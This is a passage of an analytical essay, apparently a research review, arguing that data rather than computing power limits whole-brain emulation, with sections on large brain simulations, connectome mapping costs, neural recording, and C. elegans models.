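The cell models came from the Allen Cell Types Database and the connections from the Allen Connectivity Atlas, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The atlas records experiments in which researchers injected a tracer into one place in a mouse's brain and then photographed where the labelled fibres went. These experiments show which regions send fibres to which others, and roughly how many, but not which neuron connects to which. The modellers therefore had to use rules to place nearly all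 of the 26 billion synapses, about 2,900 per neuron, across the model's 86 regions.

Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron consists of hundreds of interacting compartments. That may be enough detail for dendrites to carry out operations of their own, depending on what the compartments contain. Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, specializes in the database's "perisomatic" models, which place active ion channels at the cell body and treat the branches as passive cables. Signals fade and merge realistically on their way to the cell body, but the branches cannot produce the sodium and calcium spikes that real dendrites do.

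The full run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and took at most 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. Arkhipov noted that even much smaller detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. Feng and colleagues estimated that the run sustained 7.3 petaFLOP/s. That is less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's maximum, as expected when processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

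There is less evidence about the network's activity. The Allen Institute released a video of the simulated cortex at rest that shows one neuron in a hundred, each flashing when it fires. Neither its announcement nor Arkhipov's remarks to GeekWire mention comparing this activity with recordings from a resting mouse. Such a comparison would be feasible in principle, since experimenters can record thousands of neurons at once in a living mouse. It would show whether the simulated firing rates and correlations are roughly right.

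Arkhipov thinks that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, but he said that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or ...". He listed plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input as omissions, and said that for all of these "we need much more data than currently available".

### Fitting 86 billion neurons to brain scans

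The developers of the Digital Twin Brain handle missing data by adjusting a human-sized network until it reproduces a person's brain scans. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes running the network with up to 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips.

The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units with four types of synapse. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) derives the large-scale structure from several kinds of scan, including diffusion imaging, which tracks water moving along bundles of nerve fibres. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The fibre bundles suggest which voxels are connected, and the program fills in the connections between individual neurons at random. Zanichelli and colleagues report that each neuron in the cortex gets about 1,000 input synapses on average, and each neuron in the cerebellum or brainstem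 about 100. The modellers chose both figures, partly to keep the network manageable.

The scans used for fitting are functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue attracts more oxygen-rich blood over the following seconds, so the signal is a slow, indirect trace of neural activity. Fitting works much as it does in weather forecasting:

1. The program simulates the network under a range of parameter settings and calculates the blood-oxygen signal that each would produce.
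2. It compares these signals with the next measurement from the real brain.
3. It shifts the settings towards those that came closest, and repeats the process for the next measurement.

Lu and colleagues first fitted a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then used the results as the starting point for the full one. The full model has 49.5 trillion parameters, too many for the scans to determine, so the procedure adjusts a much smaller set of "hyperparameters". These set the distributions from which the program draws the values for individual neurons and synapses. They fitted the model to scans of a person at rest and of one performing a visual task.

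A simulation fitted in this way can correlate very well with the scans and still be wrong about nearly every neuron. A voxel three millimetres across contains roughly a million neurons. If they each fire seven times a second and the scanner takes a picture every two seconds, 14 million spikes contribute to each measurement of the voxel. If half of the neurons respond to faces and half to houses, a simulation could swap the activity of the two halves without changing the voxel's signal, and every neuron in it would respond to the wrong thing.

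The match can also conceal errors in the wiring between regions. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024), which used a version with 9.45 million neurons, fitted a time-varying external current to each region. In a simplified case, a region's activity equals its total input, and the scans show an activity of 5 and then 8. If the modelled connections deliver 3 both times, the fit will add currents of 2 and 5. If the wiring is wrong and the connections deliver only 1, the fit will add 4 and 7. Both versions match the scans exactly. The current interacts with the wiring in more complicated ways in the real model, but the more freely the fitted quantities can vary, the less a good match reveals about the connections.

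The fitted model can still be useful. Researchers studying how a drug might alter activity across whole regions may not need to know which neurons carry it. Predicting scans from a task not used in the fitting could also make the model more credible. But the hardware argument is about the brain's algorithm, and a signal that averages over a million neurons cannot show whether the simulated neurons take the same steps as the real ones.

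### Whether anyone has run a full human cortex

Simulations have reached the scale of the human brain in number of neurons. CerebroSim has 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cortex, the usual estimate for a human cortex. An earlier Japanese simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer covered the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026).

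CerebroSim's cortex has 18,432 voxels, averaging about 870,000 neurons each. Diffusion imaging determines how likely neurons in one voxel are to connect to another voxel. Most connections, however, are within a voxel. There, every neuron belongs to a standard circuit template, and the program draws synapse strengths and delays at random.

Because the synapses are random and never change, the software can avoid storing them. When a neuron fires, the program can regenerate its list of targets from the same starting number each time, much as Izhikevich did in 2005. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 per cent of the original. The method would not work for a measured connectome, because nobody can regenerate a particular person's synapses from a random number, and a synapse changed by learning would no longer match its regenerated version.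 A run with 100 trillion random synapses is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the same machine could hold 100 trillion measured ones.

The biological evidence consists of two plots showing the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in every 15 million. One plot is meant to represent normal activity and the other epilepsy. Feng and colleagues describe the first as stable and the second as more clustered and irregular, but they do not compare either with recordings from patients. The main calculation took about 48 minutes. They do not state how much brain time it covered, so readers cannot calculate the slowdown relative to real time.

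Although the team had an exascale computer, it left out plasticity because the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. The team also named the scarcity of detailed, large-scale recordings as a key challenge and acknowledged a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI.

The largest network that Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* had 230 million neurons, just over 1 per cent of the number in a human cortex. It ran on 1,024 graphics chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. Press coverage of the paper has instead credited a human-cortex run to JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, at the Jülich Research Centre. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that a team had shown that a network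 of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could be "scaled up and run on JUPITER".

Golosio and colleagues estimated the rest by building only part of the larger network. Each chip builds its share of a network without communicating with the others, so four chips can each build the share they would have in a much larger one. This shows how much memory the larger network would need and how long it would take to build. No spikes travel through it, so it doesn't show how fast the network would run or what it would do. From these estimates and JUPITER's specifications, they concluded that the machine could hold a network as large as the human cortex. Their software stores every synapse individually, which would be very important if measurements of real synapses were available to load.

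Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex as saying that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

### The case for running large networks anyway

Most people who build these simulations do not claim that they will one day become conscious and think. *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (Einevoll et al., 2019) defends them as instruments for testing hypotheses. A theory of how a cortical circuit responds to a stimulus may describe spikes, while the available measurement may be an electrical signal recorded outside the skull. A simulation can calculate the signal the theory implies, and if the real signal is different, something in the theory is wrong. On this view, a simulator is a general tool, like a telescope, and any particular brain model is a candidate to be tested and probably discarded.

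This is a good argument, and it does not depend on any of the four premises. A model can be useful because it fails, and it need not be an emulation, since a simplified network is often the clearest way to test whether a proposed mechanism could work at all. The same argument applies to Arkhipov's hopes for virtual experiments on epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, although the model first has to be accurate in whatever respects the disease affects.

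Why should the networks be so large, though? Van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2015) gave a mathematical reason in *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping between Effective Connectivity and Correlations*. Suppose each neuron has K inputs of strength J, and each input fires ν times a second, independently of the others. The average input is then proportional to K·J·ν, and the size of its random fluctuations, measured as a variance, to K·J²·ν. A modeller who wants a network one tenth the size has a few options:

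- Keep K the same. Any two neurons now share ten times as large a fraction of their inputs, so they tend to fire together more than they should.
- Divide K by ten and multiply J by ten. The average input is right again, but the variance is ten times too large.
- Divide K by ten and multiply J by √10, about 3.2. The variance is now right, and a constant current can make up the missing average. But K·J, which determines how strongly the network responds to changes in its own activity, has fallen to about a third. Fluctuations that the full network would have suppressed or amplified now develop differently, and so do the correlations between neurons.

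A modeller can therefore preserve firing rates in a smaller network fairly easily, but can preserve both rates and correlations only within limits. This matters for Einevoll and colleagues' programme because signals such as the EEG come largely from correlated activity among neurons. Across millions of cells, a small error in the correlations adds up to a large error in the predicted signal.

The argument shows that scaled-down networks can mislead, but it gives weaker support to whole-brain simulations, because a network can have a natural density of neurons and synapses without covering a whole brain. Senk (2026) describes a widely used benchmark that models the full circuitry under one square millimetre of cortex. Golosio and colleagues' macaque model joins 32 such patches, one for each area related to vision. Many of its neurons' natural inputs would come from outside these patches, so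 the model uses artificial inputs in their place. Extending the model would replace more of these with simulated ones, but this would improve accuracy only if the added neurons had roughly the right connections.

Diesmann makes a stronger claim, also quoted by Tangermann, that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". He may well be right about their dynamics, but the simulations so far give little sign of such a difference in perceiving, remembering or deciding.

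### Size and function

The checks in the table have hardly become more demanding as the networks have grown. Izhikevich's network had alpha and gamma rhythms in 2005, and RIKEN reports beta and gamma waves for the 45-billion-neuron run. Such rhythms are easy to produce, and even randomly wired networks of a few hundred neurons have them. When excitatory neurons become active, they excite inhibitory neurons, which silence the excitatory ones until the inhibition wears off and the cycle restarts. If one cycle takes 25 milliseconds, the network oscillates 40 times a second, which is within the gamma range.

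Of the largest simulations, the cerebellar model on the K computer came closest to performing a task. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) gave their model of 68 billion neurons the input for a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and found activity patterns like those recorded in animals. But in 2013 Yamazaki and Igarashi had already used a cerebellar model of only about 100,000 neurons, running in real time, to teach a robot when to swing a bat at a ball. The larger model showed that the K computer could simulate a human-sized cerebellum, but not that the extra neurons improved the reflex.

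The same comparison is starker for Spaun, a model that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012. It has 2.5 million point neurons, about one for every 34,000 in CerebroSim, yet it can recognize handwritten digits, remember lists, complete simple patterns and write its answers with a simulated arm. Its designers decided what each part of the network should compute, then calculated the connection strengths to make it do so. Spaun's abilities came from their theory of the brain's functions, and such a theory is unnecessary according to the hardware argument.

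A defender of that argument could fairly reply that the largest simulations were not a fair test of it, because most covered very little brain time, their neurons were crude, and none was connected to eyes or a body. Short duration is now much less of a limitation. The Fugaku cortex simulation runs 32 times slower than real time, so a minute of activity takes about half an hour to simulate. A minute is long enough to show the model pictures and see whether its visual areas respond as a mouse's do. That experiment would need realistic sensory input and connections specific enough to make particular neurons respond to particular features, which a faster computer would not provide.

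## Whether the wiring of a brain can be mapped

A model with the real wiring of a mouse brain needs a mouse connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, and nobody has one. Premise 2 is that researchers can map whole brains this way, down to single synapses. They have already done it for worms and fruit flies. The largest finished map covers 166,000 neurons. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many, and a human brain about 500,000 times as many.

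### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Mapping a brain destroys it. As they kill the animal, researchers flush its brain with chemicals that fix the tissue's structure. They then remove the brain and usually stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the output fibres of neurons, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues give the usual resolution requirement as 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel, the three-dimensional version of a pixel.

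The next step is to slice and image the tissue. In one common method, a machine cuts it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and a microscope sends an electron beam through each one. In another, the microscope scans the surface of a solid block, a knife or ion beam removes a thin layer, and the microscope scans the new surface. Sections can fold, warp or go missing, and a missing section leaves a gap in every fibre that ran through it. Slicing is also slow. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) calculated that a machine collecting more than 4,000 sections a day on a tape would need 8.56 years for a mouse brain, although wider knives could shorten this considerably.

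Software then aligns the images and traces each cell from one image to the next. Artificial neural networks identify which voxels belong to the same neuron and where the synapses are. They rarely make a mistake on any one image, but at 20 nanometres per image, one millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images. If the software loses the axon in one image in 100,000, it has a 61 per cent chance of tracing that millimetre correctly (0.99999^50,000). For an axon one centimetre long, the chance is below 1 per cent.

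Tracing errors can split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Human proofreaders look for these errors by scrolling through the images and checking the traced shapes. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can easily take 40 hours for a complex mouse neuron. The fly brain required about 33 person-years of proofreading.

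### What the images leave out

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells and the position and size of each synapse, but not which receptors or ion channels a cell has. It gives little direct information about which transmitter a cell releases, and it often misses gap junctions, the tiny channels through which some neurons pass current directly to each other. A map made this way therefore does not directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, or how strongly.

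Researchers can infer some of this from the images. FlyWire, the project that mapped the adult female fly's brain, lists the main transmitter for most neurons, which software predicted from the appearance of their synapses. Schons also cites a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength. To make such inferences, researchers must measure the transmitter or the strength directly in enough cells to find the pattern, which may not hold in another species or brain region.

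Expansion microscopy could supply more of the missing chemical information. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue, so a light microscope can resolve finer details. Swelling the tissue 16-fold in each direction improves the resolution limit from 250 nanometres to about 16. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a 2025 method called LICONN resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth in mouse cortex, enough to trace neurons. Light microscopes can also detect fluorescent labels, so the same images showed proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses.

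The non-profit research organization E11 Bio also uses labels to make tracing easier. In its PRISM method, viruses give each neuron a random subset of 18 proteins, and repeated staining reveals which ones the neuron has. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. Two nearby pieces of fibre with the same combination therefore probably belong to the same neuron, even if a gap separates them. In a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with PRISM as with single-colour methods.

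There are still serious obstacles to doing this for a whole brain. Viruses have to deliver the proteins to nearly every neuron, but one promising virus reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells when injected into the blood. Collins and colleagues found no established way to cut a large brain into blocks, before or after expansion, without risking the loss of tissue. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long.

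Researchers can currently label only about 20 proteins in one specimen, and nobody knows how many a good model needs. Schons warns that it could need hundreds.

### The maps that exist in late 2026

| Animal | What the images cover | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | whole nervous system | 302 | complete, for about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly larva | whole brain | about 3,000 | complete, 2023 |
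| Adult female fly | whole brain | 139,255 | complete, 2024 |
| Adult male fly | brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | complete, 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish | whole brain | about 100,000 | traced, with proofreading under way |
| Mouse | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 | traced, with about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human | one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | traced, with 104 cells proofread at release |

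The newest map is of a male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced its publication on 3 September 2026 and described it as the largest brain map to date. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* calls it a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. Because the map covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, researchers can now follow a signal from the brain to the neurons that drive the legs and wings. They can also compare the male's brain with the female's, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* points out.

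The zebrafish brain should be the next one mapped. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains, and Schons expected one full connectome to be ready in 2026. In September, Google Research still described its work on fish and mice as ongoing.

Maps of mammal brains are much less finished than their size suggests. The MICrONS consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and its software detected 523 million synapses. But by January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axons of fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons. A human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy, is less than a millionth of a brain. Reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected.

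Two American projects each set out to map about ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, roughly 2 per cent of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a change in government funding priorities in early 2025 seems to have affected one of them, although the technical work appeared to be continuing.

This record supports premise 2 for insects, and probably for small fish. Going from the worm to the female fly took 38 years and multiplied the number of neurons mapped by about 460. Going from the fly to a mouse would multiply it by a similar factor.

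### What a mouse or human map would cost

Schons estimates that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map, adjusted for inflation, to $214 for the fly and $100 for recent zebrafish work. But mouse neurons are larger and branch more, and proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 for each. To map a mouse brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to bring the total cost down to about $14 per neuron. To map a human brain for the same amount, they would have to bring it down to just over one cent per neuron.

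In 2023 the British charity Wellcome published a plan for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. By its estimates, as reported by Schons, imaging would take 20 microscopes running continuously for about five years and cost $200–300 million, and proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Its budget works out at $100–300 per neuron. The higher figure of $1,000 given above is typical of large cortical cells that are especially hard to trace. E11 Bio (2024), drawing partly on Wellcome's figures, attributes more than 95 per cent of the total cost to proofreading.

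Storage is a smaller problem than it sounds. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a mouse brain would take up 85.7 petabytes, and those of a human brain 205.7 exabytes (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, or a million terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about one exabyte for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human. Their figures are larger because they assume voxels 10 nanometres wide instead of 18, and two bytes per voxel instead of one, which together multiply the data by 11.7.

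At the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte, an exabyte of disk space costs $11 million, so storing the images of a mouse brain is easily affordable. Images of a human brain would take up 2,400 exabytes and cost $26 billion to store. Recent software can compress such images up to 128-fold without making neurons noticeably harder to trace, which could cut the cost to about $200 million.

Microscope time is a much greater obstacle for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate that imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Collins and colleagues calculate that one of the fastest recent microscopes, which costs about $500,000, would need 333,333 years. Finishing in ten years would therefore take about 33,000 of them, at a cost of nearly $17 billion. Somebody would also have to house and run the microscopes, and then proofread the results.

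### How much of this faster computers can solve

If proofreading accounts for nearly all the cost and AI can do it, then progress in computing makes the wiring easier to map. This is the best argument for treating premise 2 as partly a hardware problem, and recent results support it.

The most impressive result comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025. It breaks the images into fragments of neurons, proposes ways of joining them, and uses a network trained on thousands of checked neurons to judge whether each resulting shape looks real. On axons from mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as earlier methods. Schons explains that this makes proofreading 84 times as fast. Wellcome's estimate implied that one person could check about 800 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, while PATHFINDER's results imply 67,200.

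Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. People would still need 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, to work through a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain at 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. Dividing Wellcome's 100,000 person-years by 84 gives only 1,200, so the two baselines differ. The gain also depends on good images, and a whole-brain project would include regions with worse staining and more damaged sections than the test volume.

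Collins and colleagues describe a program called RoboEM that corrected errors about as accurately as human annotators at one four-hundredth of the cost. Schons reports that 1,000 graphics chips would have needed 226 years to process the images of a mouse brain in 2022, and that better algorithms and chips have since reduced this to one or two years.

Even so, computing power only partly explains the improvement. These networks are trained on neurons that people have already corrected. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes training a model on the decisions that human proofreaders made in earlier projects. Without decades of manual tracing, there would have been no data to train the networks on, even with faster chips. Much of the improvement also came from new methods, which would have helped on the old chips too.

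Imaging has also improved quickly, but for other reasons. According to Collins and colleagues, a microscope in a 2020 system covered about 0.028 cubic millimetres of tissue per month, while a 2024 design should cover 0.3. The newer microscope scans nine neighbouring patches with its electron beam before moving the sample, which saves most of the time spent moving the mechanical stage. Its builders expect four microscopes to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, including pauses for maintenance. At that rate, 200 microscopes, costing $100 million, could image a mouse brain in about a year.

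Light microscopes might be faster still. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million worth of them could image an expanded mouse brain in about five days and a human brain in 34 years. But their estimate combines the speed of one published microscope with a degree of expansion that its makers did not use, and assumes that the stained tissue would be clear enough to trace. LICONN, which has already been used to trace neurons, would need nearly 400 years to image a mouse brain on a single microscope.

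Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, if these methods work at full scale. He extrapolates simply from this to a cost of around $100 billion for a first human map. He doubts that progress in AI will speed up the whole process to the same extent, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be handled. Premise 2 therefore looks likely to come true for mice within a couple of decades, if the work is funded. For humans it is still a guess, because it depends on technology that nobody has built.

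### Why recording from living brains is harder

A connectome leaves out much of the physiology, and the most direct way to measure what is missing is to record neurons at work. Researchers can image a preserved brain for years, or buy more microscopes and finish sooner, but they have to record neural activity while the animal is alive, and preferably while it is doing something.

Schons gives these figures for the best recordings that distinguish individual neurons:

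| Animal | Share of neurons recorded at once | Typical measurements per second |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | 70–80% | about 1 |
| *C. elegans* | about 50% | 10 or fewer |
| Mouse | 1–2% | 6–10 |
| Fruit fly | about 1% | 8–12 |
| Human | close to 0% | thousands, from implanted electrodes |

Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, in which researchers engineer neurons to glow when calcium enters them after a spike. The glow changes much more slowly than the voltage, so it often blurs several spikes together. Other indicators respond to voltage itself, but they are dim, and the bright light they need usually damages the cells within minutes. Light also scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons in a mouse only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, which leaves most of the brain out of reach. Electrodes can go deeper and detect every spike, but inserting them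 damages tissue, and they record a few thousand neurons at most.

Zanichelli and colleagues note that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years, and has grown faster since optical methods took over. At the five-year doubling rate, going from one million neurons to the mouse's 70 million would take about 30 years, unless light scattering stopped progress first. They see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record all of a mouse's neurons at useful speeds. For humans, they consider the barriers insurmountable with any technology available now or soon.

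Chemical signals are harder to follow than electrical ones. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, out of hundreds that may affect how a brain works.

Watching neurons also does not always show how they influence each other. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. An experimenter can tell which by using light to activate A alone, but would have to repeat this for a great many neurons.

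Modellers may not need to record every neuron. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations suggested that, when the connectome is known, recordings from a small subset of neurons can greatly constrain the activity of the rest. Datasets with activity and wiring from the same animal are therefore especially valuable, but very few exist. MICrONS recorded about 75,000 neurons in its mouse before slicing the tissue, and the zebrafish team recorded about 70,000 neurons in the larva whose brain it is now mapping.

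### Data as the main bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that missing data limit brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Most connectomes have no molecular labels, few come with recordings from the same animal, and nobody can yet reliably infer a neuron's physiology from its structure. They expect the gap between mapping and recording to widen, because researchers can scale up the imaging of dead tissue much further than recording from living brains.

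A few dozen chips could already run a simple model of a mouse brain, but mapping the wiring it needs will take years and at least $100 million. This is strong evidence that computing power is not what is missing today. More hardware would still matter once the wiring data existed, but it would not produce the data. The Allen Institute made a similar point in May 2026, writing that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

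Schons proposes training an AI system on pieces of brain for which researchers have both recordings and labelled maps, then using it to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. He compares this to speech recognition software trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. He suggests recording about ten hours of activity from each cubic millimetre, and thinks the cost of recording and mapping each one might fall to between $0.5 million and $5 million.

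He calls the approach speculative and doesn't know whether 10, 100 or 1,000 such samples would be enough, so it could cost anywhere from $5 million to $5 billion. Axons between distant regions would extend beyond the sampled volumes, and the slow effects of hormones and neuromodulators might not show up in preserved tissue. Faster computers would shorten the training but not the ten hours of recording each sample requires.

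## The worm C. elegans, where wiring and computing power are both available

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the cleanest test of the strong claim, because researchers have long had both its wiring and more than enough computing power to simulate it. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. If each needed as much computation as the 639-compartment model of a rat's pyramidal cell, simulating the whole nervous system would take about 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, roughly one four-thousandth of the peak speed of a single H100 chip. Zanichelli and colleagues report that ordinary consumer hardware is enough for realistic worm models.

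The 1986 wiring diagram took 15 years to make and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Its makers combined images from five worms, and a large gap remained in its coverage of the nerve cord, as *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) points out. Researchers have since filled most of that gap.

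Yet nobody has emulated the worm. Biologists do not even know what many of its neurons do, as Emmons (2024) notes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*.

### What the worm models can do

Modellers have been simulating the worm's movements since the early 1990s. The best-known project is OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011. Its stated aim is to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). One program simulates the neurons and another a soft body in fluid. Experimenters had recorded the currents through only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers borrowed values from similar channels in other animals. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the muscles but get no sensory signals from the body. The simulated worm can crawl,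 but it can't follow a smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn.

Adding detail to the neurons was not difficult. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* (2023) uses multi-compartment models for all 302 neurons, joined by 6,702 synapses. To test a behaviour such as crawling, the researchers stimulated touch-sensitive neurons and checked whether most of the cells that biologists associate with crawling became strongly active. If they did, the researchers counted the behaviour as reproduced. This test is lenient because a network could pass by activating the right cells in the wrong rhythm.

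BAAIWorm, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence introduced in 2024, simulates the worm's brain and body together, with each affecting the other. It has 136 multi-compartment neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. Its developers checked five neurons against electrode recordings and gave the others parameter values based on cells with similar functions. They had no measured synaptic strengths, so they used an optimization program to find strengths that reproduced recorded brain activity. They did not require these to match the transmitter each neuron releases, so a synapse that inhibits in the worm could excite in the model.

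The model worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. The correlations between pairs of its neurons differ from those in real recordings by a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the model was optimized to reproduce such activity.

Lifelike movement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the simulated body of a fruit fly. They connected the fly's joint signals to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning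 took place in the added network. They did not train the worm's synapses, and warn that doing so would have made the problem worse. BAAIWorm has a worm's body and much better grounded neurons, but its developers did fit its synapses, so its zigzag movement is weak evidence that they are correct.

Some newer models attempt less but compare more of what they simulate with the living worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and reversing. It stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time and compares their responses with those of living worms. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) connects the connectome to a simulated moving body, and injects currents into the neurons of the touch circuit to trace which pathways produce which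 movements. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

One can test premise 3 directly by stimulating neurons in living worms and checking whether the wiring predicts what happens. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this for most of the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light, glow when active, and carry coloured labels that identify each cell. They held each worm still, stimulated a single neuron for up to half a second while recording the others, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later.

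The head has 188 neurons, but a session lasted at most 40 minutes, enough for 80 stimulations, so the researchers pooled results from 113 worms. They measured 23,433 pairs of a stimulated and a responding neuron, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The shortest wired route between such pairs averaged 2.1 steps, so signals often travelled through other neurons.

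Pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely than other pairs to pass the test, but a large fraction of them reliably showed no response. For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues built a connectome-constrained model that includes every route through the network. They based the synaptic strengths on the connectome, inferred from gene expression whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and used common assumptions for the time constants.

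The pairs for which this model predicted large responses did tend to have larger ones. But its R² over all pairs was below zero (1 is a perfect match), which means it predicted the size of the responses less accurately than if it had given every pair the average value.

The model matched the measurements poorly, partly because genes and synapse counts are poor guides to a synapse's effect. The neuron AFD, for example, can inhibit its partner AIY with one transmitter, but it also releases a peptide that makes its overall effect excitatory. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to their measurements, without allowing new ones. The match improved but was still poor.

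The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their neural signals may also have been unusual. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's time constants may be wrong too. But modellers should expect wrong time constants when they have the wiring and must assume the physiology. The strong claim needs premise 3 to mean that real wiring and standard equations with typical numbers are enough, and here they were not.

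### Signals that bypass the synapses

The wiring diagram also leaves out some of the communication. Neurons can release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles.

Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release these packets properly. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than ordinary worms, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. This would be expected if chemical signals bypass the wiring in ordinary worms.

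The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it nevertheless triggered responses in many neurons. Three types of responding neuron have no direct synapse from RID, and the shortest wired routes to them depend on single contacts found in only one of four mapped worms. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

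A search of the whole dataset found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in ordinary worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. Randi and colleagues think these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses, and that there are probably more. The signals were about as fast as those of other functional connections, so a modeller can't treat peptides only as a slow background influence.

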